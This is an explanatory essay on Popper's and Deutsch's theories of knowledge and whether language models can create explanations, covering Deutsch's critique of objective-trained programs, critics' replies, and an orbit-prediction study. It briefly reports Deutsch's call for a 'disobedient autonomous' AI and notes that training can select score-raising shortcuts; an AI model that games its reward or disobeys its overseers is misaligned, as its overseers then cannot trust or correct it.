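# Can language models hold explanatory knowledge? Popper, Deutsch and the evidence from AI systems

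## What Popper and Deutsch mean by knowledge, criticism and explanation

Critical rationalism is a theory of knowledge that the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) developed from the 1930s onward. It holds that people learn about the world by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses. In this view, evidence never proves a theory or even makes it probable. The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, adopted Popper's account and put more emphasis on explanation, which means knowing why something is so rather than having a rule that predicts it. Deutsch also argues that programs trained toward a set objective cannot create explanations. This claim mattered mainly to philosophers when computers mostly calculated, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs, software and scientific hypotheses. Whether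 any of this amounts to explanatory knowledge depends a good deal on what Popper and Deutsch meant by knowledge, criticism and explanation.

### Guessing and refuting

On the traditional account, science works by induction. Scientists observe many cases, notice a regularity and infer that it holds everywhere. In the eighteenth century David Hume pointed out that this inference has no logical warrant, since any number of white swans is compatible with an unseen black one. He thought people make the inference anyway, from habit. Popper agreed that it has no logical warrant but rejected Hume's claim about habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that science never uses induction, because scientists start from a problem and observe with some theory already in mind. Deutsch (2011) gives an everyday example in *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening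 chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*. By the end of 1999 he had seen many calendars, all for years beginning with 19. Going by repetition alone, he would have expected another 19, but he expected the next year to begin with 20 because he understood how calendars work.

Observation can refute a theory. "All swans are white" means "there is no swan that is not white", so one black swan contradicts it. If a theory T implies an observation O, and O fails to occur, then T is false. If O does occur, nothing follows about T, because false theories can have true consequences. Claims that something exists work the other way round, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes, because one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist but no search, however long, could prove that they don't.

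Popper knew that testing a theory is more complicated in practice. A theory yields predictions only in combination with assumptions about instruments, background conditions and other theories, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. The observation itself may also be mistaken. Popper compared accepting an observation report to reaching a jury's verdict, because people follow agreed rules, have to stop deliberating at some point, and can have their decision overturned by a later court. Refutations are therefore provisional too. Deutsch calls this general attitude fallibilism, the recognition that no source of knowledge has authority and that no method reliably certifies an idea as true or probable.

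Many scientists disagree with Popper's claim that evidence cannot make a theory more probable. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, appears to show that it can. If a theory T implies the evidence E, then observing E raises the probability of T from P(T) to P(T)/P(E), as long as T had some chance of being true and E was uncertain. Popper replied that a universal law covering infinitely many cases starts with probability zero, and dividing zero by P(E) still gives zero. He also argued that high probability is not the aim of science, because a theory that rules out more is more informative and easier to test, but therefore less probable.

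Neither reply has persuaded many Bayesians. Velthoven and Marcus (2024) side with Popper and Deutsch in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society*, but concede that mainstream ideas about scientific method run against them. The formula does help Popper in one respect. Every theory that implies E gains by the same factor, 1/P(E), however absurd the theory is, so the evidence doesn't change how these theories rank against each other. To choose between them, Bayesians use the probabilities they start with, while Popper relied on criticism. He called a theory's record of surviving severe tests its corroboration, and he meant this as a report on the past that implied nothing about the future. Critics have asked ever since why, in that case, an engineer should trust the well-tested theory over an untested one.

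### From one problem to the next

Popper summed up the growth of knowledge in a four-part schema, which Popper (1966), in *A Realist View of Logic, Physics, and History*, writes like this:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory proposed to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from that theory, and P2 is the new problem that this attempt reveals.

The discovery of Neptune fits the schema well. In the early nineteenth century astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws required (P1). Some of them guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it (TT). They used Newton's equations to calculate where the planet would have to be, so failing to find it there would have counted against their guess (EE). In 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. The success made another problem more pressing, which was that Mercury also strayed slightly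 from its predicted path (P2). Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to Neptune, proposed a second hidden planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Observers looked for decades and never confirmed it. Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915 without any extra planet.

Astronomers proposed each hidden planet to reconcile Newton's theory with an observation that didn't fit it, and Popper had no objection to that. He objected to ad hoc changes, which protect a theory without adding anything new to test. The Vulcan hypothesis was wrong, but astronomers could test it because it predicted where they should find a planet.

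For Popper and Deutsch, criticism includes much more than experiment. Popper listed four steps for testing a theory. The first three are to check it for internal contradictions, determine whether it has any empirical content, and compare it with existing theories. Only the fourth involves applying its predictions to the world. Popper also drew the schema with several tentative theories branching from one problem, each with its own errors and new problem. If the new problem is just P1 in another form, the theory has only moved the difficulty, which Popper thought could be a decisive objection.

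The schema does not refer to minds, and Popper also applied it to living species. A species faces the problem of reproducing, a way of reproducing is the tentative solution, and the struggle for survival eliminates errors. Parents and offspring may then crowd one another out, a new problem that a means of scattering the young may solve. In a review of Popper's *Objective Knowledge*, Ulf Persson (2012) points out that when criticism eliminates a theory, the person who proposed it survives and can suggest another, whereas an unfit amoeba dies with its mistake. Still, if evolution can run through P1 → TT → EE → P2, the schema alone cannot exclude a computer program. An argument for excluding one has to rest on what counts as a theory or as criticism.

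### Explanation against prediction

Deutsch accepts Popper's account of criticism but thinks that testability, which Popper used to distinguish science from everything else, cannot be what made science succeed. Prophets who name the date of the apocalypse and gamblers with a hunch also make testable predictions. In Deutsch's example, someone who has often watched a conjurer saw an assistant in half can correctly predict every time that the assistant will walk on stage unharmed, without knowing how the trick works. The prediction is a rule of thumb that stops working when circumstances change. A spectator who can predict the outcome of a cups-and-balls trick cannot tell whether it would work with lighted candles, but anyone who knows the method can. Solving the problem of how a trick works takes an explanation, by which Deutsch means an account of what is really there, what it does, and how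 and why.

Many explanations are worthless, though, and Deutsch's example is a Greek myth about the seasons. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, goddess of spring. A marriage contract, enforced by a magic seed, obliges her to return to him once a year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is an explanation because it gives a cause for winter. It is also testable, since Demeter's grief should bring winter to the whole Earth at once, but Australia is warm when Greece is cold.

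The details of the Persephone myth can be changed and it will still account for the seasons. Suppose that Persephone escaped, and that each spring she takes revenge by filling the underworld with cool air, which pushes hot air up into the human world. This story also produces summer and winter, though it is nearly the reverse of the original. So does one that replaces the whole cast with the Norse god Freyr, forever at war with the forces of cold, though its seasons are a little less regular. Refuting the myth does not solve this problem, because a Greek who learned that Australia has summer during the Greek winter could add that Demeter drives warmth out of her own neighbourhood and that it collects in the south. These changes are possible because the contract, the seed and Demeter's grief have no connection with winter except that somebody invented them to account for it.

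The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted about 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to its orbit and points in the same direction all year, so each hemisphere leans toward the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. The tilt determines how much the seasons differ at each latitude. At 50 degrees north, the noon sun stands 90 − 50 + 23.4 = 63.4 degrees above the horizon at midsummer and 90 − 50 − 23.4 = 16.6 degrees at midwinter. The solar energy falling on a square metre of level ground varies with the sine of that angle, so ignoring the effect of the atmosphere, the ground receives about three times as much at midsummer noon as at midwinter noon.

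Deutsch calls an explanation like this hard to vary, meaning that its details cannot change without spoiling what it explains. If the tilt were 10 degrees, the ratio would fall to about one and a half, and the predicted height of the sun would be wrong, which anyone can check with a stick and its shadow. If the axis turned with the orbit so that the north always leaned toward the sun, there would be no seasons. If the moon took the place of the sun, as in Deutsch's own variation, the account would no longer explain the heat, or the yearly cycle, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. And if both hemispheres had turned out to have the same seasons, no small change to the tilted-axis account could have explained that.

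His second mark of a good explanation is reach, the power to solve problems beyond those it was made for. People first proposed the tilt to explain the sun's changing height. Combined with a little knowledge of heat, it also explained the seasons. With no further modification, it explained why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, why the tropics lack them, and why the summer sun shines at midnight near the poles.

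Deutsch argues that the prediction about the south is not an induction from local patterns. He imagines an ancient astronomer who dislikes the prediction and restricts the theory, so that the seasons follow the tilt in the known world and happen everywhere else on the same dates as at home. Every observation available in ancient Greece fits both versions, so by Bayes's rule it supports both equally. But if leaning toward the sun does not warm the south, it cannot be what warms Greece either. The restricted version is therefore only a rule of thumb for predicting the seasons and no longer explains them.

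Nobody has a unit for measuring how "hard to vary" a theory is. How hard to vary it seems depends on which variations people have thought of, and a hard-to-vary theory can still be false, as Newton's theory of gravity turned out to be. The criterion works better for comparing rival theories, detail by detail, than for scoring a single theory.

### Knowledge without a knower

Popper (1978), in *Three Worlds*, describes a sense of knowledge that doesn't require a believer, unlike the ordinary sense or the textbook definition of knowledge as justified true belief. This lets us ask whether language models hold knowledge without first settling whether they have beliefs. Popper separates physical things (World 1) and mental states (World 2) from the products of the human mind (World 3), which include theories, problems, arguments, symphonies and plans. A theory is distinct from the paper that carries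 it, since different printings carry the same theory. He argues that it is also distinct from the thinking that went into it. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and only afterwards found that E = mc² followed from it. The equation was a consequence of the theory before anyone had thought of it, and there may be other consequences that nobody will ever work out.

Popper valued World 3 because its contents are open to criticism. A thought in someone's head is part of that person, but once they put it into words, other people can find fault with it.

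In the 1967 essay "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", Popper applied this view to an extreme case. He imagined a computer that calculates and prints books of logarithm tables, which go to libraries where many of the figures may never be read. Popper held that each figure contains objective knowledge even if no one ever has the thought it expresses.

Persson questions how far this idea extends. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible combination of letters, and so every true theory along with every false one, which might suggest that all knowledge already exists. A reasonable reply is that finding the right book in such a library would take as much work as writing it, because nothing there distinguishes the true books from the false or meaningless ones. The logarithm tables are different because a procedure that tracks the truth produced them, and anyone can check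 an entry.

By this standard, it takes little argument to show that a language model contains knowledge. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) adopts Popper's phrase "knowledge without a knower" and lists the weights of language models, the adjustable numbers inside them, as a medium of knowledge alongside oral tradition, writing and program code. Popper's own terms suggest a reservation, because he tied objective knowledge to content that someone has formulated in language, where others can inspect it. Nobody can read a theory off a list of weights. The model has to produce it as text first, which makes the text a clearer case of World 3 than the model is.

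The tables also help to distinguish three things people mean when they ask whether a machine can "hold" knowledge, which are containing it, using it and creating it. A printed page contains knowledge in a form that a reader can recover. Using knowledge means applying it to a task. To multiply 2 by 3, someone can look up their logarithms, 0.3010 and 0.4771, add them to get 0.7781, and find the number whose logarithm is closest to that, which is 6. A pocket calculator also uses knowledge in this sense. John Napier created knowledge when he saw, before publishing the first tables in 1614, that pairing a sequence that grows by addition with one that changes by multiplication would turn hard products into easy sums.

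The dispute over AI is mostly about the third sense. Velthoven and Marcus accept that AI can support science as calculators do, but deny that it formulates new scientific explanations. Deutsch writes that an intelligent being must have been involved wherever in the universe an explanation is found. In the 1978 lecture, Popper granted that computers can work out the logical consequences of a theory once people have built and programmed them to do so, but he emphatically denied that computers can think.

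Popper's and Deutsch's own accounts make it less clear what counts as "creating" than these verdicts suggest. Deutsch says that human minds make conjectures by rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas, with the intention of improving on them. So even if a model only recombines what it has read, that alone doesn't show that it can't create. Deutsch would have to base his case on the intention, or on the criticism that follows. Popper claims that a theory already includes its unseen consequences. In that sense a new theorem was in the axioms all along, but proving it may need ideas that no one has had before.

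### How a language model works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of weights or more. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In the first phase of training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The weights come to encode grammar, facts and many patterns of argument, because these help to predict text. In the second phase, called reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers and receives a score for each. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or software passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring kinds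 of answer more likely.

To produce text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Many current models write out long working before they answer, in which they may try an approach, run into a contradiction and start over. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever a model works out during a task exists only in the text it has written and any files it saves. Developers also connect models to other programs, so that a model can run code, search the literature or submit a proof to a checker, and receive the results as text.

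### Five questions for the cases

The five questions below are one interpretation of Popper and Deutsch, neither of whom set out criteria for judging such systems. Another reader might choose different criteria.

1. Is the guess new or retrieved? For Popper the origin of a guess has no bearing on its merit, but it does bear on who created it. A model trained on much of the written record may hand back a solution that somebody published decades ago. The comparison has to be with that record, and a new combination of old ideas counts as new.

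2. What can eliminate the guess, and is that independent of its source? The astronomers at the Berlin telescope could have found an empty field where Le Verrier's calculation put Neptune. A check that shares the guesser's mistakes eliminates less than it seems to.

3. Does a failure carry a reason that shapes the next guess? When Vulcan failed to appear, astronomers still had a precise remainder, a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 seconds of arc per century, and any successor theory had to produce that number. The death of an unfit organism removes a variant and tells the next mutation nothing. A bare numerical score lies somewhere in between.

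4. Can the standard of success itself be criticised? Deutsch describes a problem as a conflict between ideas, and one of those ideas may be the criterion that an existing explanation fails to meet. Either side of the conflict can give way. A program whose designers fix its score in advance can get better and better by that score without ever putting the score in question, though the designers may do so.

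5. Is what survives an explanation or only a working result? A table of logarithms gives the right product every time and is silent on why adding the entries should multiply the numbers. The way to find out is to alter a detail and see whether anything breaks, and then to try the result on a problem that nobody had in mind when it was made.

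## Deutsch's argument that trained programs do not create explanations, and the replies

David Deutsch expects that people will one day build machines that create explanations. He regards the brain as a computer, and any general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so a program that does what human minds do must be possible. He calls such a program an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would count it as a person. He rejects the usual approach of setting an objective and training a program to meet it. He made the case mainly in two essays, *Creative blocks* (Aeon, 2012) and *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Both are older than ChatGPT, so he had in mind chess engines and voice assistants, which could not write proofs.

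### The argument step by step

Deutsch does not number his premises, and the essays also take in child-rearing, prehistoric culture and the rights of machines. The part about training comes down to five steps:

1. Understanding comes from guessing, and since most guesses are wrong at first, a thinker needs a way of correcting them.
2. Bayesian updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but it cannot produce a new one.
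3. The search for understanding has no predetermined objective. People create their objectives as they go and revise them like any other idea.
4. Training toward a testable objective fixes the standard of success in advance, and it works by closing off whatever does not serve that standard.
5. So training toward a testable objective will not produce a thinker.

Deutsch illustrates the fourth step with chess engines. The possible continuations from any position form a finite tree, but one far too big to search completely. The engine has to find a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to the more promising branches. A person might pass up a win because another line looks more interesting, or get bored and invent a new game. A chess engine can't do either, and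 Deutsch thinks this is why it plays so well.

The 2012 essay supports the third step with an argument about specifications, which readers of the forum LessWrong examined in the discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Someone who wants a program to convert temperatures can state the right output for every input. But programmers who want a program to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the way galaxies move, could list the acceptable explanations only if they already had them, and then the program would add nothing new. Deutsch also did not think that evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by keeping the best scorers, could produce a program that passes for human in conversation, because whoever scores the candidates needs the ability that the breeding is meant to create.

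He also compared the whole approach to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment. In *Creative blocks*, he criticises Bayesian models of the mind for treating values as things that experience reinforces or extinguishes. That is now a fair description of reinforcement learning. A 2014 blog post titled *Aeon Magazine* highlights his comparison between hoping to get an AGI without understanding how it would work and expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if they are built tall enough.

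According to Deutsch's idea of the universal explainer, any person or program that can create explanations at all can, given enough time and memory, create any explanation that can be created. No program could then have just a tenth of a person's explanatory ability, so a chatbot would either have the full ability or lack it.

### What Deutsch and his followers have said since ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deutsch discussed the inevitability of AGI and the importance of disobedience with the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2023, *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*). Deutsch sees the two topics as connected. His 2019 essay borrows a textbook joke that a computer is a TOM, a Totally Obedient Moron, and proposes aiming for a DATA, a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application. Later, replying to a test for AGI suggested by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said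 that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and contrasted this with turning prompts into output (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). He is therefore applying the third step of his older argument to language models.

Deutsch's remarks on mathematics predate the AI results of 2026 but bear on them. In *Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with the investor Naval Ravikant, he says that mathematicians gain knowledge as everybody else does, by conjecture, and that mathematics differs only in its subject matter, which is necessary truths. If he is right, a follower of his cannot dismiss a machine's theorem by saying that mathematics is only calculation. A new theorem would be as good a candidate for created knowledge as a new theory in physics, and the argument would have to be about how the machine arrived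 at it.

Deutsch's followers tend to put the argument more bluntly. One of them, who had feared AI for about ten years before reading Deutsch changed their mind, argues in the forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments …* that language models remix their training text and never originate an explanation. The post also draws on Brett Hall, a podcaster who explains Deutsch's books. But Deutsch thinks that people also make conjectures by remixing, so remixing alone cannot distinguish models from people.

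People outside Deutsch's circle have made a similar point about who chooses the problem. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the year's mathematical results an achievement, "full stop", but notes that humans gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports that within a week of the news that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a colleague told him AI could not be creative because no AI had ever come up with a question of that quality.

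Häggström calls this objection moving the goalposts, and he is right when it is made in response to a proof. Andrew Wiles did not think of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody holds that against his proof of it. The accusation applies less to Deutsch, who had already treated the choice of objectives as central in 2019. But anyone who objects that the machine only solved the problem concedes that it could produce the solution.

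### Where guesses come from

Critics rarely dispute that thinking needs guesses and a way to correct them, but they ask where the guesses come from. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), an early reply to Deutsch, points out that any set of circumstances allows a vast number of hypotheses, and that a Popperian still has to say which ones to take up. Its author thinks people do this by recognition, and that no algorithm could reproduce this faculty because it follows no rules. When a reader suggested that recognition might rest on something hardwired in the brain, the author agreed that it probably bottoms out in a neural network. That undermines much of the case that no algorithm could reproduce recognition, since an artificial neural network also sorts promising options from hopeless ones without anyone having written down the rules.

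Popper left this gap on purpose. He did not think it mattered where a guess comes from, so it is hard for a Popperian to reject one just because a statistical process produced it.

The claim that Bayesian updating cannot produce new guesses met more resistance. One participant in the LessWrong discussion answered with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that begins with every hypothesis a computer program could express. A program n binary digits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra digit halves the weight. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest share the probability in proportion to their weights. Nobody needs to invent a hypothesis, because the scheme includes all of these hypotheses from the start.

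But no computer can carry out the full procedure, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs even among those exactly 1,000 binary digits long. Any practical version has to choose a few programs to examine, and that choice involves guessing. Another participant said that calling creativity "just search" is correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics.

Deutsch is right that Bayes's rule redistributes probability over hypotheses that somebody has supplied. But this tells us little about language models, because a model that writes an answer supplies hypotheses itself instead of choosing them from a list. It puts together a string of words that may never have existed before. The hypotheses it produces may be poor, as most human guesses are.

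Deutsch judges theories by arguments instead of probabilities, as he explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* (2022). Deutsch believes that the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, is already the only good explanation of quantum mechanics. Patel asked him to suppose that an AGI running on a quantum computer reported from experience that it had been in several branches at once. A Bayesian would say that the report made many-worlds more probable. Deutsch said that it would give physicists arguments they could use even against rival theories that nobody has proposed yet. On this account, a thinker needs to be able to produce and weigh arguments. Language models readily produce arguments, and experiments can test how well they weigh them.

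### Probable text and improbable theories

A different argument against language models starts from Popper's preference for informative, and therefore improbable, theories. A model writes by picking likely words, so it seems biased against good scientific theories. Felin and Holweg (2024) make a related argument in *Theory Is All You Need*, where they contrast AI's prediction from data with human reasoning from causal theories.

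What the argument says about theories is correct. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A is true in every situation where both are. Let A be "Mars moves in an ellipse" and B "the sun is at one focus of that ellipse". Johannes Kepler asserted both. He ran a greater risk of being wrong than someone who asserted only A, and he gave astronomers more to test.

The probability that a language model computes is a different quantity. For a text made of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ it is

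P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

which measures how likely those tokens are to appear in that order. It does not measure how likely the text is to be true. Suppose we take sentence A and add "or the moon is made of cheese". The longer claim is at least as likely to be true as the shorter one, since an "or" statement holds whenever its first half does. As a string, though, it is less probable, because the extra words multiply the product by further numbers below one. Here the two probabilities move in opposite directions. They also come apart in translation, since a theory has the same chance of being true in English and in Finnish but the sentences that state it do not have the same chance of turning up. And "E = mc²" is highly probable text, although Popper would have given the universal law it expresses a probability of zero.

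The probability of a piece of text also depends on what comes before it. If a prompt requests a daring hypothesis, a timid answer is less probable than a daring one. Reinforcement learning also changes these probabilities.

A better version of the argument is about content. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need”* recounts Felin and Holweg's example of a language model trained in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. Most of the writing available at the time had the sun going round the Earth, so the model would probably have rejected Galileo's view. That seems right about what it would say by default. But the writing of 1633 also included Copernicus's book of 1543 and Galileo's own *Dialogue*, published the year before the trial, so a model that had learned from them might well have set out the case for a moving Earth when asked. We cannot tell from word counts whether it could have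 devised that case without them. Most scholars of 1633 also rejected Galileo's view, and nobody takes this as evidence of a limit on what human minds can think.

### What a training objective leaves open

Deutsch's conclusion depends on inferring the fifth step from the fourth. That inference rests on an unstated assumption that a program trained toward an objective can do only what the objective specifies.

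The dark matter example shows only that programmers cannot list the acceptable explanations in advance, but an objective doesn't have to be a list. Someone who doesn't know the factors of 8,051 can still check a proposed answer, such as 83 × 97, by multiplying. Similarly, a proof checker can accept a proof that nobody had thought of. One LessWrong reader suggested treating dark matter this way, by having a program generate hypotheses and discard those that disagree with the data.

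Deutsch has a good answer to that suggestion, because the ancient astronomer's restricted theory of the seasons also agreed with the data but explained nothing. This part of his argument holds up. Nobody has written an automatic test that separates explanations from rules that merely fit the data, so designers cannot directly reward a program for producing explanations.

A fixed training objective does not limit what may develop as a side effect. Another participant in the same discussion noted that the one blind process known to have produced minds that could pass the Turing test never had passing it as a goal. Natural selection favoured genes that left copies of themselves, and it produced people who do cosmology. Deutsch could object that selection never had a fixed standard, since what helps an organism leave copies changes as other organisms change, whereas the score in a training run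 is usually defined the same way throughout. That difference is real, but predicting almost everything people have written is not a narrow requirement.

Deutsch's own account of how the human mind evolved makes the difficulty worse for him. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he argues that the ability to innovate gave early humans little or no advantage, because for hundreds of thousands of years progress was too slow for anyone to benefit from it in their lifetime. He thinks the benefit of preserving culture by copying one's elders drove the evolution of the brain. Copying something complicated requires understanding it. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and then gather dry kindling has to guess that the point is to make fire. So on Deutsch's account, the ability to create explanations arose and spread under pressure to imitate.

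The first phase of training also pushes a language model to imitate. Representing what a proof is meant to establish would help the model predict the next line, just as it helped the child to see what the groove was for. Training may not have found that solution. Deutsch notes that apes copy one another using inborn tricks, without understanding, and models may have tricks of their own, with far more examples to draw on than any ape. But he adds that copying without understanding can only reproduce fairly simple behaviour. If he is right, the complexity of what models now reproduce counts against his claim that trained programs do not create explanations.

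Language raises the same problem. Following Popper, Deutsch says that people learn it through creative conjecture and criticism. Language models have learned to use it fluently, so either they went through something like that process or there is another way to acquire at least the outward skill. Deutsch can accept the second option, but then fluent language no longer shows that a thinker produced it.

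Other writers make the general point without mentioning Deutsch. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls next-token prediction a description of "a limited slice" of what a language model does, and thinks it is ridiculous to infer from that description what models cannot do. The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* quotes a reader who expects that strong enough reinforcement learning will select for creativity and agency. This is only a forecast. Training selects whatever raises the score, including shortcuts that raise it as much as creativity or agency would.

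In the interview, Patel gave the more practical example of someone training a network on financial history and the network making a fortune. Deutsch replied that the value lay in the builder's idea of how to look for trades, and that the program deserved no more credit than a paperclip does for its inventor's success. Patel pointed out that a system like AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, starts as an almost blank network and finds good moves on its own. Deutsch allowed that this could happen in chess but not in the economy, where most of the value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. He thought a program would have to be an AGI to have such ideas.

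He conceded more here than he seems to have noticed. AlphaZero's builders could not have found its moves themselves, so the knowledge of how to play them did not come from the builders. Bruce Nielson, who hosts the podcast *The Theory of Anything* and shares most of Deutsch's Popperian philosophy, argues that if knowledge grows by variation and the elimination of errors, then a program that learns this way also creates knowledge. His argument leaves open whether any of that knowledge is explanatory.

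The first two of the five steps are sound, though the second does not apply to a program that writes its own candidates. The third is plausible as an account of research. The fourth is correct that designers who fix a score narrow what they reward. The fifth does not follow from the other four, because a system might acquire the ability to question objectives while its trainers keep their own fixed. Whether any system has done so has to be determined case by case.

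### The cat and the door handle

In January 2022, two weeks before the interview came out, Patel published the essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*. Its summary says that the universal explainers hypothesis is wrong "because it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". Patel raised both points with Deutsch in the interview.

A cat that wants to get through a closed door climbs onto a counter, jumps at the handle and pulls it down with its weight, though it has never seen another cat do this. Patel called this a theory followed by an experiment, and asked whether the cat had at least a limited kind of creativity. Deutsch thought it did not. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees no wolf has ever met, and copes because its genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with trees. Another wolf in the same position would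 do the same thing. Similarly, the program that sends a cat onto a branch can also send it onto a door handle. He added that a dog caught in a bush just shakes itself, because it has no notion of making matters worse for a moment in order to get free.

This is a possible explanation of the cat, but Deutsch gave no way to tell an inherited program that copes with anything new from a small amount of creativity. The explanation is therefore easy to vary, which makes it a bad one by his own standard. He also gave storytelling as an example of something no animal can do, calling it "the same kind of activity as forming an explanation". That example is less convincing now, because within a year ChatGPT was telling stories to anyone who asked. A defender can reply that those stories rework human ones, but that would mean that the ability to tell stories does not show an ability to form explanations.

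Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, meaning they could not total a bank deposit slip. He also cited a correlation of about 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch attributed differences between people mostly to culture and to what they want to learn, except in cases of brain damage. He suggested that the twins might resemble each other because some unidentified trait makes different adoptive parents treat them alike. This explanation is easy to vary, because the trait could be anything, and Deutsch granted that neither the genetic theory nor his own really explained the figures.

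None of this refutes universality, because the claim is about what a mind could explain given unlimited time and memory, and people may differ greatly in how fast they reach explanations. Still, the claim supports Deutsch's argument less than he wants. He starts from the brain's ability to run any program, but a laptop can also do that, and most laptops do not explain anything. The ability to explain must come from the software, and he says himself that nobody yet knows how to write it. The existence of universal explainers also does not rule out limited ones, just as a pocket calculator can compute some functions without being a universal computer.

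Deutsch holds that nobody should call something impossible without explaining what prevents it, so he would ask what could stop a being that creates one explanation from creating others. For a language model, the obvious candidates include weights that stay fixed while it works. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes another familiar picture, in which intelligence has a single scale and narrow AI ranks below us because its range is small, even where it outperforms people. That picture also fits language models badly, because their range is wide and their failures differ from ours. It is safer to judge whether each result is an explanation than to decide first whether the system that produced it can create explanations.

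### Whether anything could count against the claim

If a program produced a new explanation, someone who holds that only people create explanations could say that the idea was already in the training data, the prompt or the programmers' minds. If none of these replies worked, the only one left would be that the program is a person. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* accuses Hall of this kind of move, retreating to an unfalsifiable position during an exchange. Hall said that he had never claimed only humans could be universal explainers.

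The critic proposes another criterion, whether a system's organisation keeps regenerating the conditions it needs to persist, as a cell's does and a clock's doesn't. But a bacterium meets this criterion and has never explained anything, so the criterion seems to identify living things rather than things that can explain.

The accusation is partly correct. Deutsch uses "people" to mean all entities that can create explanatory knowledge, so "only people create explanations" is true by definition, and no discovery could conflict with it. Popper would have objected to the string of ad hoc excuses, but not to a claim merely because no experiment can test it, since he thought philosophical theories could be discussed critically even though they were not science. Unlike the definition, Deutsch's claim about training is about the world and could turn out to be false.

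He also seems to rule out the obvious way of testing it. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, he holds that no test of behaviour can identify an AGI, because an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge was in the input and how much the program created. Yet he judges extinct species by what they made. In *David Deutsch*, a September 2025 interview with Joel Hellermark, he said that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have had explanatory knowledge, because their technology had too many parts that needed to fit together for genes alone to account for it. Nobody observed these species thinking, so Deutsch inferred their explanatory knowledge from their technology by ruling out genes as the only source.

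Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a language model, with the written record in place of the genes. This is harder, because the record is enormous and may contain an old idea under another name, but they can search it. It would count against Deutsch if a trained program produced a hard-to-vary explanation with reach that was absent from the record, and its users had supplied the question and perhaps a check but not the idea. He could still reply that the program had become a person, but he would then have to accept that training toward a testable objective had produced a person.

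## A network that predicts planetary orbits, and one built on Popper's rules

Astronomy has both a rule that predicts planetary orbits and an explanation of them, which makes orbits a convenient first case. Kepler's laws of the early seventeenth century, including the one about ellipses, predicted where a planet would be but gave no reason. In 1687 Newton published one. The sun and a planet attract each other with a force

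F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion, and so do the tides and the fall of a stone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict orbits and then looked for Newton's law in it.

### Accurate orbits, five wrong laws

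Vafa, at Harvard, and three colleagues at MIT simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of these bodies every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a little over two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million weights, and its training data consisted only of coordinates.

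The network predicted orbits very well, even in solar systems it was not trained on. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

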